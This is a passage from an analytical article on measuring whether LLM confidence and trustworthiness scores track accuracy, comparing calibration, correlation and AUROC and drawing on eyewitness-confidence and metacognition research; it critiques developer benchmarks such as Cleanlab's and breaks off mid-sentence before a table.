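Many researchers treat ranking as more important than calibration, because a tester can recalibrate the scores afterwards. Platt scaling, for example, replaces the score S with σ(A·S + B), where σ is the logistic function and the tester chooses A and B to fit a set of labelled answers. The order of the answers stays the same as long as A is positive. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function, so it can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers. If every answer has the same score, neither method can rank them.

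Recalibration often works very well. Mbacke and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that its own answers were right. On real Google queries, temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable parameter, cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.322 to 0.016. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it cut the ECE only from 0.325 to 0.183. Temperature scaling can pull scores toward 0.5 but cannot move one from above 0.5 to below it, so it doesn't correct high confidence in answers that are mostly wrong. A classifier that also used the disagreement among sampled answers and the model's record on similar questions reduced the ECE to 0.040.

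Mbacke and colleagues think that tools should aim for probabilities, since a probability can rank answers and also lets a user weigh the consequences of errors directly. Recalibrating a score requires labelled answers. Cleanlab offers a recalibrated version of TLM's score, but according to its documentation, users must first fit it to ratings. In Cleanlab's *Add custom evaluation criteria for LLM outputs and calibrate trustworthiness scores*, teams supply their own quality ratings for this purpose. CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo* likewise recalibrates UQLM's scores in a separate step. Mbacke and colleagues argue that needing labelled answers is no real burden, because nobody should deploy a model without testing it on labelled data anyway.

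A score calibrated on labelled data can be read as a probability only if those data resemble the user's own. Suppose that, on every task, a tool gives a "high" score to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a "low" score to the rest. On trivia, where the model is right 90% of the time, 97% of the high-scoring answers and 69% of the low-scoring ones are right, so the developer changes the two scores to 0.97 and 0.69. A customer then uses the tool on contracts, where the model is right 60% of the time. There, 86% of the answers scored 0.97 are right, as are 27% of those scored 0.69.

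Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, saw both good and bad transfer in one experiment. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on trivia and Google queries to state its uncertainty, using two different training rewards. One rewarded a low Brier score. The other rewarded agreement with an entropy score that they had first put through Platt scaling. They then tested both versions on the maths problems of GSM8K, which had played no part in the training:

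| | ECE, trained tasks | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.0% | 32.2% | 0.54 |
| Brier reward | 15.7% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy reward | 7.2% | 3.2% | 0.67 |

On GSM8K, the two trained versions rank answers equally well, but one version's stated probabilities are off by about 3 percentage points on average and the other's by 33. If a developer reported only AUROC, customers could not tell which version they were buying.

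## What research on eyewitness confidence found about the same correlation

Psychologists have studied the same problem in witnesses since the 1970s. A witness picks someone from a police line-up and states how sure they are, and a jury has to decide how much to trust that confidence. Researchers stage a crime or show a film of one, then ask the witnesses to identify the culprit in a line-up. They know who the culprit is, so they can label each decision right or wrong and compute the correlation r between the labels and the witnesses' confidence.

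*The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that the first correlation coefficients mostly fell between 0 and 0.20. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite a review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a study with 40 witnesses would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.25 about two times in three. Courts acted on these results, and in 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court cited a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" when it advised trial judges to stop telling jurors that they may consider a witness's certainty.

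### Which witnesses the correlation covers

*Choosing, Confidence, and Accuracy* (Sporer et al., 1995) pooled 30 studies. Across all witnesses, the correlation was about as weak as in earlier reviews, whose averages ranged from little more than 0 to 0.29, according to a later American Psychological Association brief. Among witnesses who picked someone, the average correlation was 0.41, consistently higher than among those who said the culprit wasn't there. In all 30 studies, witnesses who picked correctly were more confident on average than those who picked wrongly.

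Only witnesses who pick someone testify against that person, so 0.41 is the more relevant figure for a court. Wixted and Wells show that later papers still cited the 1995 review as proof that the relationship is weak.

Variation in viewing conditions also affects r. Lindsay, Nilsen and Read (2000), in *Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses’ Versus Investigators’ Confidence*, argue that r stays low when all witnesses see the culprit under the same conditions, because they then differ little in how well they can identify him. In an earlier experiment, r averaged 0.36 within the four viewing conditions but was 0.59 with all four pooled. Real crimes vary widely in how well witnesses see the culprit, so Lindsay and colleagues expect a stronger correlation across real cases than most experiments find.

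Pooling groups can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. In the 2000 experiment, witnesses who watched a three-minute film were right 85% of the time and rated their confidence at 7.6 out of 11 on average. Those who watched a ten-second film were right 33% of the time and averaged 4.1. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy within each group, these differences would still have given a pooled r of about 0.33, assuming groups of equal size. In that case, a court that already knew how long a witness had watched would learn nothing more about accuracy from the witness's confidence.

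### How a low correlation can hide good calibration

Juslin, Olsson and Winman argued in *Calibration and Diagnosticity of Confidence in Eyewitness Identification* (1996) that a low r doesn't show that confidence is a poor guide. A court wants to know how likely an identification is to be right, given the witness's confidence. If witnesses are perfectly calibrated, their confidence equals that probability, but r can still be low because it also depends on how many witnesses use each level of confidence.

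Suppose two groups of witnesses are both right 70% of the time and perfectly calibrated, so a juror could treat any witness's stated confidence as the probability that the witness is right. In the first group, half the witnesses say 60% and half say 80%, which gives a correlation (r) of 0.22 between confidence and accuracy. In the second, half say 40% and half say 100%, and r is 0.65.

Juslin and colleagues tested witnesses an hour or a week after the event and plotted the share of correct identifications at each level of confidence. The plot showed a strong relationship despite a low correlation, according to *The relationship between confidence and accuracy with verbal and verbal + numeric confidence scales*. Brewer and Wells found the same pattern in a 2006 experiment. The correlations were only 0.32 for one culprit and 0.36 for the other, but witnesses with 0–20% confidence were right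 27% of the time and those with 90–100% confidence were right 85% of the time.

Wixted and Wells illustrate the point with 30 invented witnesses who each picked someone:

| Confidence (1–5) | Witnesses | Right | Share right | Share right, picks of the suspect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 38% | 60% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 71% | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% | 100% |

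Across the 30 witnesses, the correlation between confidence and accuracy is 0.36. Among the witnesses who picked the suspect, it is 0.39, even though all of those with the highest confidence are right.

### Accuracy at high confidence

The last column leaves out identifications of fillers, the people in a line-up whom the police know to be innocent. Fillers aren't prosecuted, so a court only needs to know how often a witness who picks the *suspect* is right. Wixted and Wells recalculated published results on this basis. In 15 experiments with comparable scales, suspect identifications made with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 63.7% for those made with 0–20% confidence. Half the line-ups in a typical experiment contained the culprit, so guesses would be right 50% of the time.

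They also obtained the data from three of the 30 experiments that Sporer and colleagues had reviewed. The average r was 0.37, so confidence statistically accounted for only 14% of the variance in accuracy. Yet accuracy averaged 97% at the highest confidence level and 61% at the lowest.

Part of the improvement on the 2006 figures comes from the change in counting. In a fair six-person line-up without the culprit, only about one mistaken pick in six falls on the innocent suspect. If 85% of picks are right, there are 5.7 right picks for every wrong one. Counting only a sixth of the wrong picks raises that ratio to 34 to 1, or 97% right. The same change raises 27% to about 69%. This count gives the court the figure it needs, but the witnesses are no better at judging their own memory.

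The 97% also depends on five conditions, which Wixted and Wells call "pristine":

1. The line-up contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect doesn't stand out.
3. The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be there.
4. The officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is.
5. The witness states their confidence at the time of the identification.

Accuracy at high confidence can fall sharply when the second condition isn't met. It fell to about 70% when researchers used an altered photo of the culprit as the innocent suspect.

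A witness's confidence can grow after the first identification. Jennifer Thompson looked at a set of photos for nearly five minutes before she said "I think this is the guy" about Ronald Cotton. She became certain after encouragement from the police, and in 1985 a jury convicted him largely on her testimony. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In experiments, remarks such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses by about one standard deviation.

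### The dispute over real line-ups

Police records don't directly show which identifications were right, but researchers can estimate how many were from how often witnesses picked fillers. In a Houston field study, high-confidence witnesses picked 72 suspects and 17 fillers. There were five fillers for every suspect, so 17 mistaken picks of fillers imply about three mistaken picks of suspects. That leaves roughly 69 correct identifications out of 72, or 96%. The estimate assumes the line-ups were fair, which the researchers checked on a sample of 30.

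Critics doubt that such conditions are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a commentary by Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan, who found that US police commonly meet some of the five conditions but not others. *Convicting with confidence?* (2022), which Loftus wrote with Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, warns against relying too much on eyewitness confidence. Wixted and Wells limit their conclusion to places that meet the five conditions.

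Another uncertainty is how often the suspect is guilty. A study of 306 line-ups in Northern California found no prior evidence against the suspect in 40% of them. If identifications are 97.1% accurate when half the suspects are guilty, their accuracy falls to about 95% when 35% of suspects are guilty, as estimated for Houston, and to 79% when 10% are guilty.

High confidence may also be less reliable when the witness had a poor view. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (Moore, Zwemer and colleagues, 2025) lists studies in which accuracy at high confidence fell below 95%, for example because the culprit was far away or the witness was poor at recognising faces. In the paper's own experiment, 1,055 children and adults watched a theft through virtual-reality headsets, and high confidence didn't reliably indicate accuracy. But too few adults were highly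 confident for the researchers to plot the relationship between confidence and accuracy for adults, so the experiment provides little evidence about confident adults.

None of these objections is a reason to use r as the measure. The two sides disagree about how accurate confident witnesses are in practice, which can't be determined from a correlation coefficient.

### Separating self-knowledge from habits of answering

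Researchers who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, ran into a related difficulty when measuring how well a person's confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. In these studies, a person answers many questions and rates their confidence in each answer. For years a standard measure was gamma, which compares every right answer with every wrong one and ignores ties. It takes the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, subtracts the number in which the wrong answer does, and divides the result by the sum of the two numbers. In the earlier ten-answer example, the right answer scores higher in 22 pairs and the wrong answer in 2, so gamma is 20/24, or 0.83.

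Both gamma and r can change when a person merely becomes more reluctant to say "sure". Suppose two people each get half their answers right. For both, the inner feeling of certainty follows two equally wide bell curves, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, with means 1.5 standard deviations apart. They can report only "sure" or "unsure", and one is more cautious:

| | Less cautious | More cautious |
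|---|---|---|
| Right answers called "sure" | 77% | 23% |
| Wrong answers called "sure" | 23% | 1% |
| r | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Gamma | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Distance between the curves, estimated from the first two rows | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cautious person appears to have less self-knowledge when measured by r and more when measured by gamma, although the two people sense their errors equally well. If both reported the feeling itself on a fine scale, each would have a gamma of 0.71 and an AUROC of 0.86.

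Masson and Rotello (2009), in *Sources of Bias in the Goodman–Kruskal Gamma Coefficient Measure of Association*, showed that gamma calculated from ratings systematically differs from its true value under realistic conditions. They recommended alternatives based on signal detection theory, which models how confident a person feels separately from the cut-off for saying "sure". The last row of the table uses a simple version of this approach, which works only because the example assumes bell curves.

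Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A Signal Detection Theoretic Approach for Estimating Metacognitive Sensitivity from Confidence Ratings*, proposed a measure called meta-d′ for tasks with two possible answers. The standard measure of performance on such tasks is d′, the distance in standard deviations between the evidence produced by the two kinds of stimulus. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own evidence would need in order to produce the observed confidence ratings.

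Easier tasks tend to produce more informative confidence ratings even if a person's insight stays the same. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to Measure Metacognition*, therefore recommend measuring efficiency by comparing meta-d′ with d′, for example by dividing meta-d′ by d′. A person with a meta-d′ of 1.4 and a d′ of 2.0 has an efficiency of 0.7. Fleming and Lau distinguish efficiency from bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence.

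### What carries over to scoring tools

Because r is calculated the same way for witnesses and LLMs, a tool with a modest r may still give scores that users can take at face value. A higher r may only mean that the tool has detected which questions are hard. A company that already knows its contracts are harder than its invoices should therefore also check r or AUROC within each type of document.

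Lucky guesses affect tests of LLMs too. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. One knows 80% of the answers and the other 20%, and both guess the rest. A tool gives every known answer a high score and every guess a low one, which is the best any tool can do. Its AUROC is 0.97 on the stronger model and 0.75 on the weaker one, because a larger share of the weaker model's right answers are guesses. AUROC is independent of accuracy only if the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay the same, and in this example the distribution for right answers differs between the models.

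Meta-d′ is harder to apply to LLMs because it needs a task with two options and a model of the evidence behind each choice, whereas an LLM's free-text answer can take countless forms. Its measure of efficiency is also more useful to researchers studying how well a model monitors itself than to a customer who wants to know how many errors a score will catch.

*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) found that the choice of questions can reverse the correlation. In 16 experiments with two-option questions, people's confidence was positively related to accuracy on questions that most people got right, but negatively related on questions that most got wrong. This would be expected if confidence follows the popular answer. A score based on agreement among an LLM's repeated answers has a similar weakness, since it is high when the model keeps naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

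The 97% accuracy of confident witnesses does not carry over to LLMs. Even human witnesses are not well calibrated on every task. *Calibration of Confidence among Eyewitnesses and Earwitnesses* (Olsson and Juslin, 2002) reports overconfidence in identifying voices. The 97% also excludes mistaken picks of fillers, which the police can immediately recognise as mistakes. Someone reading an LLM's answers usually can't identify wrong ones this way, so every wrong answer with a high score has to count as an error.

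## Testing a score across several models

A claim that scores "correlate with accuracy" on several models can refer to three different correlations. The within-model correlation uses the answers of one model at a time. The pooled correlation uses all the models' answers together. The between-model correlation uses one point per model, made up of the model's average score and its accuracy.

### One set of answers, three results

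Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions. A gets 90 right, and the tool scores all its answers 0.9. B gets 50 right, and the tool scores all its answers 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Mean score of right answers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.757 |
| Mean score of wrong answers | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.567 |
| r | does not exist | does not exist | 0.44 |
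| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The pooled scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the pooled accuracy is 0.7, so r = (0.190 / 0.2) × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.44. For AUROC, there are 140 × 60 = 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Of these, 5,000 pair an answer from A with one from B, and the tool ranks 4,500 of them correctly. The other 3,400 pairs each come from a single model and are all ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74.

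The between-model correlation is 1, since the points (0.9, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) lie on a line. The tool is also perfectly calibrated. But it doesn't help someone who has only A's answers find the ten wrong ones.

Pooling models can also make a good score look bad. If the right and wrong answers stay the same, but the tool gives A's right answers 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.5, and B's right answers 0.9 and its wrong ones 0.8, then r and AUROC are both 1 within each model. When the models are pooled, AUROC is 0.46 and r is −0.14, because B, the weaker model, gets the higher scores.

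If every model gives the same number of answers, the pooled covariance of score and correctness is the average within-model covariance plus the covariance between the models' average scores and their accuracies. In the first example this is 0 + 0.04 = 0.04, and in the second it is 0.017 − 0.026 = −0.009. The pooled figure alone doesn't show how much each part contributed.

A between-model correlation also needs more models than most tests include. With two models, the correlation is always 1 or −1 unless they tie on average score or accuracy, because any two points lie on a line. With three models whose average scores are unrelated to their accuracy, the correlation still exceeds 0.9 about 14% of the time, assuming both are normally distributed. With five models, this falls to about 2%.

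### Choosing a model or checking an answer

If models with higher average trustworthiness scores also tend to be more accurate, a company with no labelled answers could compare several models and choose the one with the highest average score. To predict that model's accuracy, the company also needs the scores to be calibrated in the same way for every model.

Someone deciding which of a single model's answers to check needs the within-model figure for that model. The pooled figure matters to a service that sends questions to several models and applies one threshold to all their answers. Even there, a simple rule such as "check everything from B" may catch most of the errors the scores would catch, so the tool should get credit only if it beats that rule.

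Real scores show this pattern. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on two sizes each of two open model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, and reports that the larger models got lower uncertainty estimates. The larger models were also right more often on TriviaQA, so average confidence and accuracy rose together. But within the larger Llama model, BSDetector's AUROC on those questions was only 0.53. Confidence that rises with model size may help in choosing a model, even though in this case it was almost useless for checking individual answers.

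### Cleanlab's results, 2023 and 2024

Cleanlab's tables all show within-model results and report AUROC instead of r. In 2023 Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on two OpenAI models and four question sets, including GSM8K and SVAMP (school maths problems) and CSQA (common sense). BSDetector combines agreement among sampled answers with the model's check of its own answer.

| | Text-Davinci-003: accuracy | AUROC | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | AUROC |
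|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 12.5% | 0.867 | 47.5% | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 65.7% | 0.936 | 75.3% | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 71.5% | 0.743 | 72.7% | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 69.8% | 0.828 | 73.5% | 0.817 |

BSDetector beat plain agreement among samples and the self-check alone in all eight tests. It also beat average token probability, which was compared only for Text-Davinci-003. BSDetector's results varied little between the two models, whereas the self-check's result on GSM8K went from 0.521, almost guessing, with one model to 0.831 with the other.

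The better way to compare answers depended on the dataset. When Chen and Mueller replaced their own similarity measure with simple word overlap, AUROC rose from 0.769 to 0.857 on CSQA but fell from 0.817 to 0.650 on TriviaQA.

The 2024 tests of TLM covered more models. The GPT-4 figures come from the launch post by Athalye and colleagues, and the rest come from *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude* (Goh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). An answer counted as correct if it matched the one known answer, and no LLM was used as a judge. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, and in Diagnosis the model names a disease from a patient's description of symptoms.

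| TLM's AUROC | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.994 | 0.913 | 0.745 | 0.659 | 0.335 |
| ARC | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.248 |
| SVAMP | 0.973 | 0.933 | 0.855 | 0.788 | 0.185 |
| Diagnosis | 0.711 | 0.697 | 0.679 | 0.722 | 0.043 |
| TriviaQA | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.775 | 0.817 | 0.042 |

Goh and colleagues compared TLM with average token probability and a self-rating from 1 to 5. TLM had the highest AUROC in 19 of the 20 tests. The exception was GPT-4o on Diagnosis, where token probability reached 0.730, so their claim that TLM did better on every dataset and model is slightly too strong. They also measured accuracy among the 80% of answers with the highest scores. On that measure, TLM did worse than the self-rating once, with GPT-4o mini on GSM8K (82.1% against 84.2%), although TLM's AUROC was higher.

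This is a good result for TLM when methods are compared on the same answers, but it is poor evidence that TLM works equally well on any model. If the scores follow bell curves, catching 80% of the errors means flagging about 0.3% of the right answers at an AUROC of 0.994, and about 60% of them at 0.659. A company that had tuned its checking of maths answers on GPT-4 and then moved to the newer GPT-4o would have lost nearly all the benefit.

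### Why the maths results differ so much

Stronger models can still make plenty of errors for a tool to find. GPT-4o, for example, was probably wrong on about a quarter of the GSM8K problems. Dropping the fifth of its answers with the lowest self-ratings left a set in which 74.5% were right. The self-ratings had an AUROC of 0.504, which is close to chance, so dropping those answers should have left accuracy about where it was.

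Having few errors also makes an AUROC less certain, but doesn't lower it. GPT-4 was right on 94.6% of ARC, which means about 63 errors if Cleanlab used all 1,172 questions of the challenge test. The 95% margin of error on its AUROC of 0.861 is then roughly ±0.05, so the differences between the three OpenAI models on ARC could easily be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain Claude 3 Haiku's much lower 0.619.

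Answer format is a more likely explanation for the maths results. GPT-4 got only 46.5% of GSM8K right in Cleanlab's test, though it solves most such problems when it writes out its working, so the prompt presumably led it to give a bare answer. BSDetector generates its extra samples with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and removing that prompt in the 2023 tests lowered its AUROC on GSM8K from 0.951 to 0.837. If TLM kept the step-by-step prompt, its score compared a bare answer with several reached by written reasoning, and a mismatch exposed the error. If GPT-4o already wrote out its working in the original answer, as newer models tend to do, the extra samples had no such advantage.

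Some labels could also be wrong because GPT-4o gave right answers in a form that the matching rule rejected. But this can't explain all the answers marked wrong. If such rejections were random, even a perfect tool would reach an AUROC of only 0.5 + 0.5b, where b is the share of answers marked wrong that really were wrong. The observed AUROC of 0.659 therefore requires b to be at least about 0.32.

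Haiku's self-rating was close to chance on all five sets (0.48 to 0.55), and Anthropic doesn't release token probabilities, which TLM uses when they are available. So for Haiku, TLM probably had little useful signal except agreement among samples. Agreement misses errors that a model repeats, which may be what happened on ARC.

The tables cannot confirm any of these explanations, because the same model both answered the questions and computed the scores. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-4o therefore changes both the answers and the scorer. A tester could separate the two effects by having each model score its own answers and the other's, which gives four AUROCs instead of two.

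### Scores from a different model

According to Athalye and colleagues, TLM can score any pair of prompt and response, including answers from another LLM or from a person. The AUROCs in the table above don't cover that use.

For the BSDetector paper, Chen and Mueller gave GPT-4 the TriviaQA answers of a weaker model, Text-Davinci-003, and asked whether each was correct, without providing the answer key. GPT-4 was right 83.7% of the time. Calling every answer correct would have been right about 70% of the time, so GPT-4's verdicts added information. But they were far too inaccurate to replace an answer key, and right-or-wrong verdicts can't rank answers that were judged the same way.

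### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Ou and colleagues ran 16 methods on the four small Qwen and Llama models, and seven of them also on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The models had to give bare answers without reasoning. The best average ranks went to two closely related methods, Deg and EigV. Deg measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another, and EigV turns the same similarities into an estimate of how many distinct meanings the samples contain. Here are the AUROCs of BSDetector and Deg, in that order (HumanEval is a set of programming tasks):

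| BSDetector / Deg | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.35 / 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.55 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.37 / 0.52 | 0.76 / 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.45 / 0.81 | 0.44 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.81 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.41 |

These BSDetector figures are much lower than Cleanlab's, probably in part because of the models used. BSDetector relies on a model that can judge its own work, and the three methods that include a self-judgment all did better on the Qwen models than on the Llama ones. The low GSM8K figures also come from models that got very few of those problems right.

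No method kept the same rank across all the models. On TriviaQA, BSDetector had the highest AUROC of all 16 methods with Qwen3-1.7B and the second lowest with Llama-3.2-1B. P(True), a form of self-rating, was best with Qwen3-4B (0.86) and worse than guessing with Llama-3.2-3B (0.49). Ou and colleagues describe Deg and EigV as consistently better than the rest, but their overall ranking leaves out DeepSeek-V3, where BSDetector beat both on all three tasks.

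Mbacke and colleagues tested larger commercial models. They compared a model's stated confidence with three methods based on the meanings of 20 extra samples, and reported the best of the three each time, which slightly favors the sampling methods.

| Stated confidence / best sampling method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science, multiple choice) | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.58 |
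| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.69 | not tested |
| Natural Questions (Google queries) | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.78 |

The task matters more than the model here. Stated confidence wins on SciQ and loses on SimpleQA with all four models, while on the other two datasets the winner depends on model size. On SciQ, stated confidence improves as the GPT models get larger, but the sampling methods get worse, perhaps because larger models give the same answer more often, leaving less disagreement to measure.

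The classifier that Mbacke and colleagues trained on labelled answers did keep its lead, with the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 tests and one 0.004 below the highest in the other. But it is retrained for each task and model, so this is evidence for collecting labels, not for any fixed formula. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.71 to 0.91.

Results also differ between studies of apparently the same model and task. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested the probability of the whole answer as a score for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA and found an AUROC of 0.84, while Ou and colleagues found 0.60. Differences in prompts, labels or the exact version of the model may explain this gap, which is larger than most gaps between methods in either study. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested only this model and expected their main findings to hold for other sizes, but the results of Ou and colleagues make that doubtful.

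A less obvious problem in comparing methods is that they may score different answers. This happened in tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, where the model got 50% of TriviaQA right when the prompt also asked for its confidence, and 61% when the score came from token probabilities. Some of the questions also differed. Cleanlab avoided this problem in 2024 by using the same prompts for every method.

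### Newer models, and Full Fact's report

The newest models in these comparisons date from spring 2025. For models released in 2026, tests such as those by Lee and Sánchez cover only stated confidence. A buyer can't infer from those tests how BSDetector or TLM would do on the 2026 models, because stated confidence often ranks above agreement among samples on one model and below it on another.

In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report whose subtitle mentions chatbots' "confidence problem". Staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand on five criteria. One criterion, transparency, includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty. This concerns the answer's wording, so it isn't a numerical score that could be correlated with accuracy. Many answers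 were reliable, but chatbots also presented outdated facts as current.

Another criterion, consistency, is closer to what BSDetector measures, because it covers whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time. Someone could use such data to test whether consistent answers are more often right, but ten weeks of daily answers would still cover only 22 questions. A chatbot that relies on an outdated benefit rate will repeat the same error every day, so its 70 answers to a question are not independent observations.

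### Averages, worst cases, ranks and Elo ratings

A study of five models and three tasks gives 15 results for each method, and readers want one. The 15 results for BSDetector and Deg show how much depends on the summary:

| | BSDetector | Deg |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Worst result | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Results below 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Tests in which it beat the other | 7 | 8 |

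Deg has a clearly higher average, but the two are almost level on wins. In the table by Mbacke and colleagues, the two measures put different methods ahead. Stated confidence has the higher average (0.72 against 0.71), but the sampling methods win eight tests to seven.

An average should be reported with its spread, because TLM's average of 0.83 on GSM8K describes none of the four models well. But a small spread doesn't by itself make a method good. Ou and colleagues treat stable results across tasks as a sign that a method is credible, and they count BSDetector as stable. On Llama-3.2-1B, its results stay between 0.44 and 0.53, which is about as good as guessing.

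The worst case is useful to a buyer who expects to change models, provided the individual results are precise. Suppose a tool has a true AUROC of 0.70 on every model, and a study measures it in 15 tests with a standard error of 0.05 each. The lowest of the 15 results will be about 0.61 on average, and the lowest result tends to fall further as a developer tests more models.

Average rank weights all the tests equally, but it depends on which methods are compared. Deg and EigV differ by at most 0.002 in AUROC on each of the 15 tests, so a method that scores below one nearly always scores below the other and drops two places instead of one.

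Ielanskyi and colleagues propose Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each combination of a model and a dataset counts as a game, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. A program draws pairs of methods and games at random and adjusts the ratings after each one until they settle. If method A is D points above method B, its chance of winning the next game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Unlike average rank, Elo can compare methods that were never tested on the same data, so long as both have met some of the same rivals. Ielanskyi and colleagues also entered a random score as a player, which shows whether the leaders are any good or merely better than bad competition. On models without instruction training, the random score's rating was high, because all the real methods did poorly there.

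The methods' ratings also varied by task. Perplexity was above average on instruction-trained models but was not the best method for any single task. Simple methods often did about as well as elaborate ones outside question answering.

Elo ratings don't account for the size of a win. BSDetector's lead of 0.002 over Deg with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA counts as much as Deg's lead of 0.36 with Llama-3.2-1B. When only these two methods are compared, Deg wins eight games to seven, which gives it a 23-point Elo lead. Without DeepSeek-V3, Deg wins eight to four and its lead grows to 120 points. The games are also not independent, because two sizes of the same model family tend to produce the same winner.

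A buyer who has settled on one model and one kind of task doesn't need these summaries, because the result for that model and task is more informative, even with a wide margin of error, than a precise average over models the buyer will never use.

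## What a developer's own benchmark can and cannot show

Most of the published evidence for TLM comes from Cleanlab. That is normal, since a developer has to test a tool before selling it, and a developer's test can be a good one. But it directly establishes only that one version of the tool, used with certain LLMs, ranked the answers to certain questions this well. To conclude that the tool will also work on a customer's documents, a reader has to accept five premises:

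1. The test questions, and the errors LLMs make on them, resemble the customer's.
2. The test questions played no part in the design of the tool.
3. The developer set up the rival methods as carefully as its own.
4. The correctness labels are independent of the tool.
5. The developer reported all the results, not only the good ones.

A developer's published figure can be correct but irrelevant to a customer whose questions are unlike those in the benchmark. The benchmark can also make the tool look better than it is if the developer tuned the tool on the test questions, compared it only with weak competitors, used correctness labels that contain the same mistakes the tool makes, or reported results selectively.

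### Cleanlab's labels and tables

Cleanlab's tests are strongest in how they label answers as correct or incorrect. The 2024 tests used questions with a single known answer and no LLM judge, so the tool and a judge could not share mistakes. But the 2023 hand check of TriviaQA answers relied on the developers' own judgment, and it is unclear from the paper whether they could see the scores while they checked.

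Cleanlab also published results for each dataset and model, so readers can check the summaries against the numbers. They don't always match. Goh and colleagues claim that TLM won on every dataset and model, but as already mentioned, it did not win with GPT-4o on Diagnosis. The gap of 0.008 in AUROC hardly matters to a buyer, but readers could not have found the exception without the table.

Cleanlab writes that TLM lets a team "ensure" an error rate below 1% on ARC while reviewing less than 20% of GPT-4o's answers, and that the other scores can't do this. Of the 80% of answers that TLM scored highest, 99.2% were right, compared with 98.7% of the top 80% by token probability. If Cleanlab used all 1,172 questions, TLM's top 80% included seven or eight errors and token probability's included about 12. With so few errors, TLM's true error rate could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%, so the result doesn't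 show that TLM can ensure a rate below 1%.

The summary in the launch post by Athalye and colleagues errs in the other direction, understating the best result. TLM can generate several answers and return the one with the highest score, which they say cuts GPT-4's errors by up to 10%. In their table, errors fell by 17% on GSM8K (from 53.5% of answers to 44.4%) but by less than 1% on TriviaQA, which a reader could not tell from "up to 10%".

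The same post says that in benchmarks, TLM's scores were "better-calibrated" than those of existing approaches. The comparisons in its main text measure AUROC and the error rate among the highest-scoring answers. Both depend only on how the scores rank the answers, so neither is evidence of calibration.

### Did the test questions shape the tool?

Chen and Mueller compared several designs for BSDetector on the same four datasets they used for its main results, and they mention no separate development set. When a developer uses test data to pick the best of several designs, the winning design probably scored well partly because it happened to suit those particular questions.

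The choice of similarity measure, which compares the sampled answers with the original one, shows how much can depend on the datasets. These are the AUROCs for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

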